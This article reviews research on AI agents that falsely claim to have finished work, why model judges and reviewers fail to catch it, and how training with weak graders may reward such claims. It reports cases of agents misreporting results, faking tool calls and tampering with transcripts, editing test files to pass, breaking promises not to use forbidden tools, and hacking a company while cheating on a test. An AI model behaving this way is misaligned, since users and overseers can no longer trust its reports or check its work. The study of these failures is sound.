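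The recommender was an awkward test because the program had to choose 50 articles from 90, of which only 45 were genuine, so any full list contained at least 10% misinformation when the target was 5%. Differences between models also accounted for 24% of the variation in scores, compared with 5% on sepsis. A safety lead alone raised the team's score by an average of 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the lead and document together raised it by 8.5. Something other than diffusion of responsibility therefore probably produces most of the gap on this task. Part of the explanation may be that, as Shen and colleagues found, single agents tended to add hard-coded safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams almost always relied on a language model's predictions alone.

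Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, because their software worked with Anthropic's agent tools. The earlier study included two GPT models and found no consistent gap between teams and single agents for them. That isn't strong evidence that GPT agents check each other more, because GPT-4.1 already had low ethics scores when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

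Better models haven't removed the problem either. In the April study, the sepsis gap almost disappeared when Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, which all came later, had large gaps in the second study. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the April coders had to get a colleague's approval and the later basic team had no review. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that the next model will fix the problem by itself.

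Training agents to ignore the limits of their assignments would also be a mistake. As Srinivasan and colleagues point out, developers often want an agent to keep to its assigned task, and an agent that edits other agents' files whenever it sees fit can do damage. The safety lead avoids this conflict because its assignment is to check the whole program.

### Agents that did check

Agents don't always accept each other's word. In a Google DeepMind study of 100 proof-writing agents, some agents checked work that others had submitted and reported it as invalid. Proofs may be unusually easy to check, because a written proof contains everything another agent needs to verify it, whereas an agent checking the claim "all 40 files converted" has to find the folder and look at the files.

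Something similar happened on AITRAP when one of Lei and Lei's own agents withdrew 50 items in under a second as a stress test. The platform's automatic monitoring missed it, and Lei and Lei learned of it at least six hours later from a public post by somebody else's agent.

Some evidence about orchestrators is favourable. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, people using the model inside Anthropic reported positively on its resilience to wrong conclusions from subagents. These are informal impressions with no count given, and they seem hard to reconcile with the sepsis result, where the same model had the widest gap.

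Both can be true, because an agent may be good at doubting a claim it reads and still fail to look for a problem nobody has mentioned. In the basic sepsis team, the coders couldn't send messages, so Mythos Preview had few wrong conclusions to resist. The team lacked an agent that ran the whole program. When the agents had a group chat, the team recovered about nine tenths of the gap.

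## Why do checkers approve unfinished work?

ChatDev has review and testing phases, but it delivered an unusable chess program. The program compiled and passed review, but no agent had compared it with the rules of chess. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* describes this as a common pattern. Many of the checkers in its transcripts looked only for compilation errors or leftover "TODO" comments, even when their prompts asked for thorough verification.

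### Tests that accept any move

In another example from the MAST researchers, MetaGPT wrote a chess program along with tests for it. The published extract has one test each for the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king. Each test puts the piece on the board, makes a legal move and expects the program to accept it. None of the five tries an illegal move, so this function would pass them all:

```
def move_piece(start, end):
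    return True
```

The program's list of legal moves covered only pawns and was followed by the comment "Add more piece logic here". A tester who runs these tests can truthfully report that they passed, but an unfinished program can pass them too.

A reviewer can also look closely at work and still misjudge it. In a peer-review system, two agents calculated how long a painter needs for the remaining rooms of a building. One got the right answer, 49 hours, and the other got 14. The second agent reviewed the first one's solution, rated its confidence 10 out of 10, and objected that the calculation should have been 84 − 35 = 49 instead of 84 − (7 × 5) = 49, although the two are the same. It then repeated its own answer of 14.

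A check that ran the code did better. HyperAgent's editor reported that it had changed a function, but it hadn't. The agent that runs code then tried a test script, which failed because the function lacked the new option. From that failure, the agent concluded that the edit was missing, without having to judge whether the editor's report sounded right.

### How often the claims were false

Advani studied false success on a larger scale and tested whether other models could detect it. The agents all worked alone, so the results show how hard the checker's job is but not how often teams fail at it.

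The larger of the two datasets contains 9,876 customer-service conversations from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench. Agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, handled requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The benchmark's software checked the final state of each run against the task's requirements and found 1,730 failures. Advani then searched the closing messages of the failed runs for phrases that suggest a claim of success, such as "successfully" and "all set", or an honest report of failure, such as "I cannot". On a sample of 200, the search results matched human labels 91.5% of the time.

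| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, share of failures | Honest failure, share of failures | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 0.4% |

The remaining failures were ambiguous. The last column, calculated from the others, is the better guide to how often a customer would be misled. In retail, the agents failed in about 22% of runs and claimed success in nearly half of those.

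The rates also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before answering, but in the transcripts Advani read, it used this reasoning to argue that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Some of these false successes may not be the agent's fault. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the simulated customer made critical errors in 12% of retail conversations and 6% of telecom ones. If the customer asks to exchange the wrong item, an agent that makes the exchange and says so has reported its work accurately, but the final database won't match what the task requires.

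The second dataset comes from AppWorld. Its agents end a run by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording, and automated tests checked whether they had done the task. Advani excluded runs with no status and agent designs that always write "success". That left 1,879 runs that failed the tests, from two designs. The agents had recorded success in 1,425 of them, or 75.8%.

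The same two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in total, including on tasks they did complete, so about 71% of their success reports were false. These agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are very old by the standards of December 2026, and current models would probably do much better.

### Could other models tell?

Advani gave transcripts to five judge models and asked whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were in their answer. Advani then converted the answers into a suspicion score between 0 and 1 for each run, and evaluated the judges by *AUROC*. This is the probability that a judge is more suspicious of a randomly chosen false success than of a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5.

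The customer-service test used about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. With samples of this size, a guessing judge would usually score between 0.42 and 0.58. Here are the results for four of the versions that Advani tried:

| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | All of the agent's text removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
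| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |

No version exceeded 0.65. Neither a checklist of five things to verify nor an instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn helped. The task specification listed the expected actions, so a careful reader could have compared them with the agent's tool calls. Sonnet scored 0.63 with the list of expected actions and 0.64 without it.

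On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54. Advani presents this as a second failure of the same kind, but the test can't show that. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task in 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, so the correct answer was always "no". A perfect judge that answered "no" with full confidence each time would score exactly 0.5, because every pairing of a false success with an honest failure would be a tie.

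Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37 on AppWorld, so it was usually less suspicious of runs that falsely reported success than of runs that honestly reported failure. It could see only the list of app calls, so the reported status can't have influenced it.

### What the judges relied on

In customer service, the judges seem to have relied partly on the agent's tone. Advani found that, across three judges, the average suspicion score was 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs that ended in confident language than for runs that ended in an admission or a handover to a person.

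If an agent writes "I'm unable to process this refund", a judge should conclude that the refund didn't happen. But a confident claim of success is much weaker evidence than an admission of failure, since agents write "your refund has been processed" both when it has and when it hasn't.

A small experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of tone. Advani took runs in which the agent had admitted failure and had GPT-4o rewrite only the closing messages, as confident claims of success. The new wording alone changed the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 11 of 45 runs each (24%).

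The judges did little better when Advani removed everything the agent had written, so tone also can't be the whole explanation. The remaining tool results can look reassuring too. Suppose a customer wants to return two items and the agent returns one. The tool reports a successful return, and its output doesn't mention the other item.

For AppWorld, Advani suggests that judges took a long, complicated series of calls as a sign of success. The evidence for this is weaker, because on the easiest tasks the false successes averaged 23 calls and the honest failures averaged 37. A preference for long runs would have made the judges more suspicious of the false successes.

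Sometimes a judge can't find a fault because it isn't shown the evidence. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated support desk by inserting a single fault into each of a set of correct runs. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and this reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because the text it read was the same in both.

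Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the matching correct runs flagged

The score was zero for the judge that saw only the reply. It rose to 0.69 when the judge could see every step but was asked to assess only the reply, and to 1.00 when it was told to check each step. An orchestrator that reads only a subagent's final message is in the same position as the first judge. The perfect score probably overstates what full access would achieve in practice, because these were short scripted runs with one known fault, and Advani's judges did poorly with full transcripts.

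### Why simple classifiers did better

Advani also trained simple classifiers. One counts words and word pairs in a customer-service transcript and learns from labelled examples which ones predict false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks it hadn't seen in training, and a small neural network did no better.

The classifiers had an advantage over the judges because they had been trained on many labelled runs from the same benchmark. They could learn that a phrase like "has been successfully" was a warning sign in this setting, while the judges had to rely on what such phrases usually mean. But this knowledge didn't transfer well between airline and retail conversations. Classifiers trained on one and tested on the other scored 0.71 at best.

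Part of the advantage may also come from the labels. Advani counted a failed run as a false success only if its closing message contained certain confident phrases, but a real success could have any closing message. A classifier can therefore gain some accuracy by recognising the phrases used for labelling. Advani tested for this by hiding the 30 most useful features, which barely changed the result, and by removing the closing message, which lowered the AUROC only from 0.93 to 0.92. These results suggest that the classifier doesn't depend much on the phrases. However, the first test, and apparently the second, allowed the same tasks to appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier could have recognised difficult tasks instead.

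If a company could review only the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, while the best judge would find 13%. About half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. The classifier never checks whether the customer got the refund, so it is only a way to decide which runs to review first.

The AppWorld classifier scored higher, with an AUROC of 0.95, but on a less useful task. It used the order of the agent's calls to distinguish false successes from honest failures. Agents that falsely reported success had often read a lot of data without changing anything, for example by listing payments repeatedly. Honest failures more often contained repeated attempts to place an order. But once a run is known to have failed, the status field already shows whether the agent reported it honestly. Telling the 1,425 false reports of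 success from the 589 true ones is harder, and Advani's AppWorld data contained only failures.

### Judges that look at the result

Models judge agents better when they can see the effects of the agent's actions. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs of agents operating phone apps, about half of them successful. Their best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with up to 48 screenshots from each run, agreed with the final human label 90.9% of the time. This is close to human level, as pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs before discussing their differences. Showing judges the agent's own reasoning made no difference to one model's performance and slightly improved another's.

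Accuracy and AUROC aren't directly comparable, and these runs included many failures that the agent may never have disguised. But the result is evidence against the idea that models generally can't judge whether an agent has finished.

In the 2026 study *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the judge could generally detect when an agent claimed success without having done the task. One agent had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached, and the judge reported that it hadn't met the requirement. The judge had explicit criteria and the agent's tool calls, so it could check whether the agent had met a specific requirement.

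Another agent in the study, while booking flights, described a confirmation page without taking the snapshot it needed to see the page. It then added both flights to the user's calendar as "confirmed" and reported that the booking was complete. Because the calendar entries were real, a later checker could easily have taken them as evidence of the booking.

Checkers that rely on screenshots can also miss mistakes. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a model judged 120 runs on desktop software from the agent's actions and screenshots, and agreed with humans on 95. A program that directly read the application's state agreed with humans on 113. Many of the important mistakes were tiny on the screen, such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

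Models can also inspect the state themselves. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges tools to search the web, look through files and databases, or operate office software after an agent had finished. This raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77, compared with reading the transcript alone. The improvement was largest for presentations and very small for GPT-5-mini on databases.

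Access to tools doesn't make up for every difference between models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them. Even the best of these judges made many mistakes, because an agent that can open the folder still has to decide which files to open and what to look for in them. Allowing more investigation steps improved the scores, but more reasoning didn't consistently improve them.

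### The 3% in telecom

False success was rare in Advani's telecom conversations, possibly because the customer could check the agent's claims. In the airline and retail conversations, only the agent can see or change the records. A telecom customer also has a simulated phone, with 15 tools for reading its state and 15 for changing it. If the agent wrongly says the mobile data is working again, the customer can check the phone and correct the agent.

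This suggests that false claims become less common when someone other than the agent can observe the result. A false claim about a refund may survive until the end of the conversation because the customer has no bank account to check. In telecom, the agent could learn about the problem in time to try again or admit it can't fix it.

But Advani had only one domain of this kind and 15 false successes in it, and rightly treats the explanation as a hypothesis. Telecom also differs from the other domains in several other ways:

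- The work is troubleshooting. Whether a phone has a connection is usually more obvious than whether an agent followed all the conditions for an exchange.
- The benchmark scores telecom tasks only by whether the final state meets certain conditions, such as having a working connection. Airline and retail tasks can fail on other details of the database.
- The customer often carries out the repair. An agent that has guided someone through their phone's settings has less reason to write "your request has been processed".

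The last point could also affect the count, because many of Advani's search phrases concern refunds, bookings and orders, and a claim like "your data should work now" matches none of them. The search left about 80 telecom failures ambiguous. If all of them were false successes, the rate would be about 21% instead of 3%. That is still less than half the rate in the other domains, so the wording of the search probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

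It's also unclear how much the customer checked independently. Barres and colleagues deliberately let the simulated customer use its tools only when the agent asked, so that it couldn't solve the problem alone. A customer who looks at the status bar at the agent's request provides useful information, but that is different from reviewing the agent's work sceptically. A better experiment would keep the tasks and scoring the same and change only whether the customer can see the result.

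### Two reviewers who read the same summary

A second reviewer seems like an obvious protection against a bad check. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of unfinished work. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

or 9% of it. Now suppose both read the same confident summary, "all 40 files converted", and neither opens the folder. If the summary fools the first reviewer, it may well fool the second. In the worst case they miss exactly the same 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

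Most pairs of reviewers will fall somewhere between these cases. If each misses a share m, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then

share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations among judges picking the better of two responses. Spotting unfinished work is a different task, so the table below only illustrates how correlations of this size would affect a pair of checkers that each miss 30% of unfinished work.

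| Relation between the two reviewers | ρ | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 9% |
| Average among ten judges built from five small open models | 0.21 | 13% |
| Average among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 21% |
| Same mistakes | 1 | 30% |

For a larger panel, Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

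Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones by this measure. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. A unanimous "approved" from such a panel is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

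The stronger models are still better reviewers. The three frontier judges were right about 92% of the time on the main test, and the five open models, when asked for a direct comparison, about 66%. With the correlations measured there, two frontier judges would both be wrong about 5% of the time, and two open models about 16%. High correlation mainly reduces the benefit of adding a second strong judge.

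### Does a reviewer from another family help?

Choosing a reviewer from a different model family than the agent that did the work may help avoid shared mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models from several families solve problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, then judge their own and each other's answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

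The models were open, with at most 72 billion parameters, and the tasks were self-contained problems. Reviewing an agent's report on 40 files is different, because a reviewer can't detect that nine files are missing by reasoning about the report, even if it reasons differently from the agent.

More recent studies of the mistakes *judges* share give less reason to rely on using a judge from a different model family. Hossain and colleagues found that mistakes were almost as correlated among three Gemini models (0.40) as between frontier judges from different companies (0.42). Among their small open models, judges built on the same model shared more mistakes than judges built on different models on one dataset, and fewer on another. Capability seemed to matter more, as the correlation between frontier and open judges was only 0.07.

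*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a similar result from a system in which an auditor certifies the verdict on a claim. Replacing a Qwen auditor with one from Google's Gemma family didn't make the certificates more independent of the judge. The larger Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. On a scale where 1 means two judges err on exactly the same claims, this pair scored 0.78, while two Qwen judges of different sizes scored 0.52.

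Even a checker built on a different type of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev. This could be due to shared training, unclear grading rules, or disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers, but the study couldn't separate these causes.

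The fact-checking study held the evidence fixed, so it couldn't test the effect of having reviewers look at different things. For the team with 40 files, what the reviewers look at may matter more than which company made them. Two models from different companies will both start from the same false sentence if they read the orchestrator's report. A short script that tries to open every file might have faults of its own, but its result wouldn't depend on the report.

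## Does training teach agents to look finished?

Developers also use checkers to train models. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a set of automated tests. If the grader accepts an unfinished job because the model reported it as finished, training reinforces the false report along with the work.

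### When a false claim earns more

Suppose an agent in training has converted 31 of 40 files and can't convert the rest. It can report the 31 or claim all 40. A false claim earns 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if the grader catches it, and an honest partial report earns h. If the grader catches false claims with probability d, then

average reward for a false claim = (1 − d) × 1 + d × 0 = 1 − d

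so claiming pays when 1 − d is greater than h. With h = 0.4:

| Chance that the grader catches a false claim (d) | False claim earns on average | Honest report earns | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | The false claim |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | The honest report |

The break-even point is d = 0.6. Training can favor whichever ending scores higher on average, as long as the agent's attempts include both kinds. The agent doesn't have to know these numbers or plan to deceive.

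In this model, weak verification during training causes false completion claims. A grader that caught every false claim would never reward one, however large its reward for finished work. The agent keeps the habit that training rewarded when it joins a team, even though the training grader is no longer present.

A developer with a weak grader could change the rewards instead. Suppose d is 0.3 and a caught false claim earns −1 instead of 0. A false claim then earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, the same as an honest report, so even a penalty as large as the reward for finishing only makes the two equal. Raising h, the reward for an honest report, also helps, but if admitting a gap earns nearly as much as finishing, the agent may learn to give up on work it could have done.

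Many RL setups give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An agent that honestly reports failure then gets 0, so falsely claiming success has a higher expected reward unless the grader catches every false claim.

The score also usually covers the whole attempt. Smyth and colleagues point out that a single reward at the end can reinforce steps that no grader examined. If an agent reads 200 proofs carefully, claims to have read 240 and gets a high score, training reinforces both the careful reading and the false claim. This can happen even when the grader has the full transcript, if it gives only one score.

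Full transcripts can also be unreliable evidence. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. According to Smyth and colleagues, some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

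Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues that offers some evidence that training can teach agents to look finished. In that study, training on human feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators, without a matching gain in correctness.

### OpenAI's explanation for o3

OpenAI has given much the same explanation for its reasoning model o3, which sometimes made false claims about its own actions. Smyth and colleagues report that the company attributes these claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In its 2025 announcement of GPT-5, OpenAI said more generally that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task because lying earns a high reward in training.

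These statements deserve some weight because OpenAI could inspect the graders and the training runs, but they are still a diagnosis rather than an experimental result. To test the diagnosis, researchers could train two copies of o3 with graders of different quality and compare how often each copy made false claims.

OpenAI's remedy was to train models on impossible tasks and reward them for admitting that they can't do them. If the developer knows that a task is impossible, even a weak grader can reject every completion claim without inspecting any work. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) adds that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to acknowledge its limits or ask for clarification when a task is impossibly large or under-specified. The article also gives pretending to have completed a task as an example of the most common failures in current use.

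GPT-5 did better than o3 on both measurements OpenAI published with the announcement. When the company removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, 4.8% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 2.1% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training on impossible tasks may not explain all of the improvement.

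Outside testers at Apollo Research saw a similar change. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, but would still give auditors falsified measurements and break explicit promises not to use forbidden tools.

OpenAI compared o3 and o4-mini before and after a different kind of training, which taught them to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In tests for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information, o3's rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training had less effect on a set of realistic conversations, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. These conversations included cases where ChatGPT claims to have improved a user's code but hasn't.

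OpenAI warns that the two results come from different methods and aren't directly comparable. The training also made the models more aware of being tested, which may explain some of the improvement. Even so, ordinary false claims seem to have been harder to train away than more dramatic kinds of deception.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a later experiment in which Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to confess, when asked, to any violation of its instructions in its latest response. The confession is separate from the response, and the idea is to reward it without changing the rewards for the original task. In a team of agents, an orchestrator would have to ask for the confession, and it may not ask if it already accepts the subagent's report.

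### What if training never rewarded a false claim?

The explanation so far requires the grader to have accepted some false claims, but agents could learn to make such claims even if it never did. Suppose every training task was short enough that the agent always finished it and then said so. The agent may have learned to do the work and report it, or just to end with a report of success. Both would have earned full marks in training, and they would differ only on a later job that was too long or tedious for the agent to finish.

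This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a well-known example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right through the level.

A small extension of the reward model includes both explanations. Let q be the share of training tasks that the agent finishes. An agent that always claims success earns q + (1 − q)(1 − d) on average, and an agent that reports honestly earns q + (1 − q)h. The difference is

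advantage of always claiming success = (1 − q)(1 − d − h)

With d = 0.3 and h = 0.4, the advantage is 0.15 if the agent finishes half of its tasks and 0.015 if it finishes 95%. If it finishes all of them, the advantage is zero, however good the grader is. Training on those tasks can't teach the agent to admit unfinished work, because there is none.

Smyth and colleagues discuss both explanations for the results of OverclaimBench but didn't test either. Training records could help decide between them, because finding rewarded false claims would support the first explanation and finding no false claims at all would support the second. OpenAI's statement about o3 supports the first, at least for that model.

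OpenAI's remedy should help under either explanation, because training on impossible tasks rewards the agent for honesty and also gives it examples in which claiming to have finished differs from finishing. The remedy's success therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Some of this tendency may also predate RL. People usually finish a review before writing it up, so a model trained on human writing may have learned to end reviews by stating that they are complete. The studies discussed here don't measure how much this contributes.

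### Hard tasks and hard-to-check tasks

Both explanations predict more false claims on harder tasks, because finishing them takes more work but writing "all 40 files converted" does not.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents used inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. METR reported that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR also documented agents that fabricated or misrepresented their accomplishments. 80,000 Hours blames training that rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem.

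The pattern is weak evidence for that reading, although the reading is plausible. Agents leave hard tasks unfinished more often than easy ones, so an agent that misreported a fixed share of its unfinished work, for any reason, would do it most often on the hardest tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt describes the behaviour in more detail in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), based on working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often in teams with an orchestrator. Greenblatt calls it *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that the agent acts as if its aim were to look successful. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code, and the agent's summary described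 the work as an "additive approach".

In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. When Greenblatt later asked about the problem, the agent turned out to know about the errors.

According to Greenblatt, agents tended to skip the parts of a job that were hardest to do and to check. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically said at once that they hadn't, so the information was often available to them but left out of their reports. Greenblatt attributes this mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during RL, and thinks the behavior reflects a jumble of habits that scored well in training more than deliberate deception.

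The essay rests on one researcher's experience, mostly with difficult, long-running projects, and Greenblatt acknowledges that this kind of use probably makes the problem more common. Some of the examples could also be failures of skill, since an agent that can't tell whether a program works may give a confident report in good faith. That explanation is less convincing for the setup script, because its errors were visible to the agent.

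### Agents trained on short attempts

An agent trained only on short attempts may stop early even when it has plenty of time. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thinking vs. Doing* by training web-browsing agents with different step limits. A step was an action such as clicking a link or running a search.

The experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, and WebArena, a collection of tasks on websites modelled on real ones. It reserved 62 tasks for testing and used the other 750 for training, with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps. After each round, the model was trained to imitate only the successful attempts. With a limit of 5, every attempt it imitated was therefore at most 5 steps long.

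The 5-step agent learned quickly and then got worse with further training. In the tests, it often stopped too early even though it was allowed far more steps. The 20-step agent made longer attempts but learned slowly. It first picked up habits like clicking random links, because these appeared in some successful attempts and the reward didn't distinguish useful steps from useless ones.

The researchers then let the limit grow during training, from 10 steps to 30. These are the success rates from their larger experiments:

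| Training | WebVoyager (427 tasks on real websites) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit growing from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, the agent with a fixed limit of 10 steps used fewer and fewer steps as training went on. With the growing limit, attempts got shorter at first, then longer once the limit had risen.

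This is good evidence that the length of training attempts affects when an agent stops, since the researchers set the limits themselves. But they point out that a short limit also produces fewer successful attempts to learn from, so the 5-step agent had less training data as well as shorter examples. Short attempts in this kind of training also can't be the only cause, because the original model already stopped too early on some tasks. When the researchers asked it to reconsider after it had signalled completion, it changed its action about a quarter of the time.

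An agent that stops after five steps can still say that it hasn't finished, so early stopping alone doesn't explain false claims. But this training never rewarded such a report, because an attempt scored 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the model imitated only the attempts that scored 1. In the larger experiments, another model labelled each attempt as a success or failure, and its labels matched WebArena's own checks 88.9% of the time. Any unfinished attempt that it mislabelled as a success became an example to imitate.

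Shen, Bai and colleagues didn't measure false claims, but they give an example of something close to one. An agent was asked to find a software project created in 2022. It found one from 2021, noted that the project didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway.

Greenblatt makes a related guess about much larger models. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of context. Training might have taught it this if long attempts were penalized, or if the harness cut them off at the context limit and counted them as failures. A shortage of context can't fully explain early finishing, because agents on OverclaimBench often skipped files with plenty of context left. Still, an agent that learned to finish early could carry the habit into tasks where it no longer makes sense.

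### Models that follow the grader

Training could teach a model just to end with a confident report, or it could teach a broader tendency to work out what the grader rewards and provide it. Højmark and colleagues call the broader tendency *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave the same way when the grader rewards honesty.

To solve this, they changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader at OpenAI that rewards completing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership demands honesty. For the other copy, the documents reversed the two preferences. The documents never described how a model had behaved, so they contained no behaviour to imitate.

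Both copies then took a test in which an agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and must break the promise to complete a coding task. The researchers compared an early and a late version of o3 from the same RL run. This is how often each broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed that the grader rewards completion | Believed that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
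|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers chose which beliefs to instil, so this is causal evidence that beliefs about the grader affect honesty, provided that the documents didn't change the model in other ways. The comparison between early and late is weaker because it comes from a single RL run. (These versions had also had no safety training, so they weren't the o3 that the public used.)

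During RL, the model's behaviour came to depend more on the grader, but RL doesn't seem to have created its willingness to break promises. The early version broke its promise more often before it read any of the invented documents than it did under either belief.

The same thing happened with choices that have nothing to do with honesty, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the late version followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly than the early version did, though the increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The change was much smaller when the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented EU law.

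Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with a grader that was easy to fool. The grader ran a set of tests, which the models learned to pass by editing the test files. For one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the trained version. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points before training and 15 after. This is close to an experiment on weak grading, but it lacks a third version of each model trained with a grader that the model couldn't fool, so some of the increase might have come from RL of any kind.

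Other evidence suggests that models from more than one company take their graders into account. In a transcript published by OpenAI, a model's reasoning about how to answer a survey includes the statement "we only care about grade for this conversation". Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which found an internal representation of the grader. When researchers steered the model against this representation, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

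These results show that a model's honesty can come to depend on what it expects the grader to reward, which makes it more plausible that graders also shape completion claims. An agent's training may have included thousands of graders that rewarded finished work and few that checked for skipped work. The results don't measure false completion directly, since an agent that breaks its promise in the promise test still does the coding task.

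### Have newer models improved?

On OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models left 219 reviews incomplete and disclosed this in only 14 of their reports. The other 205 reports (93.6%) were misleading, and 48.4% of the 219 explicitly claimed a complete review. For the three Claude models in the same tests, 73% of reports on incomplete reviews were misleading.

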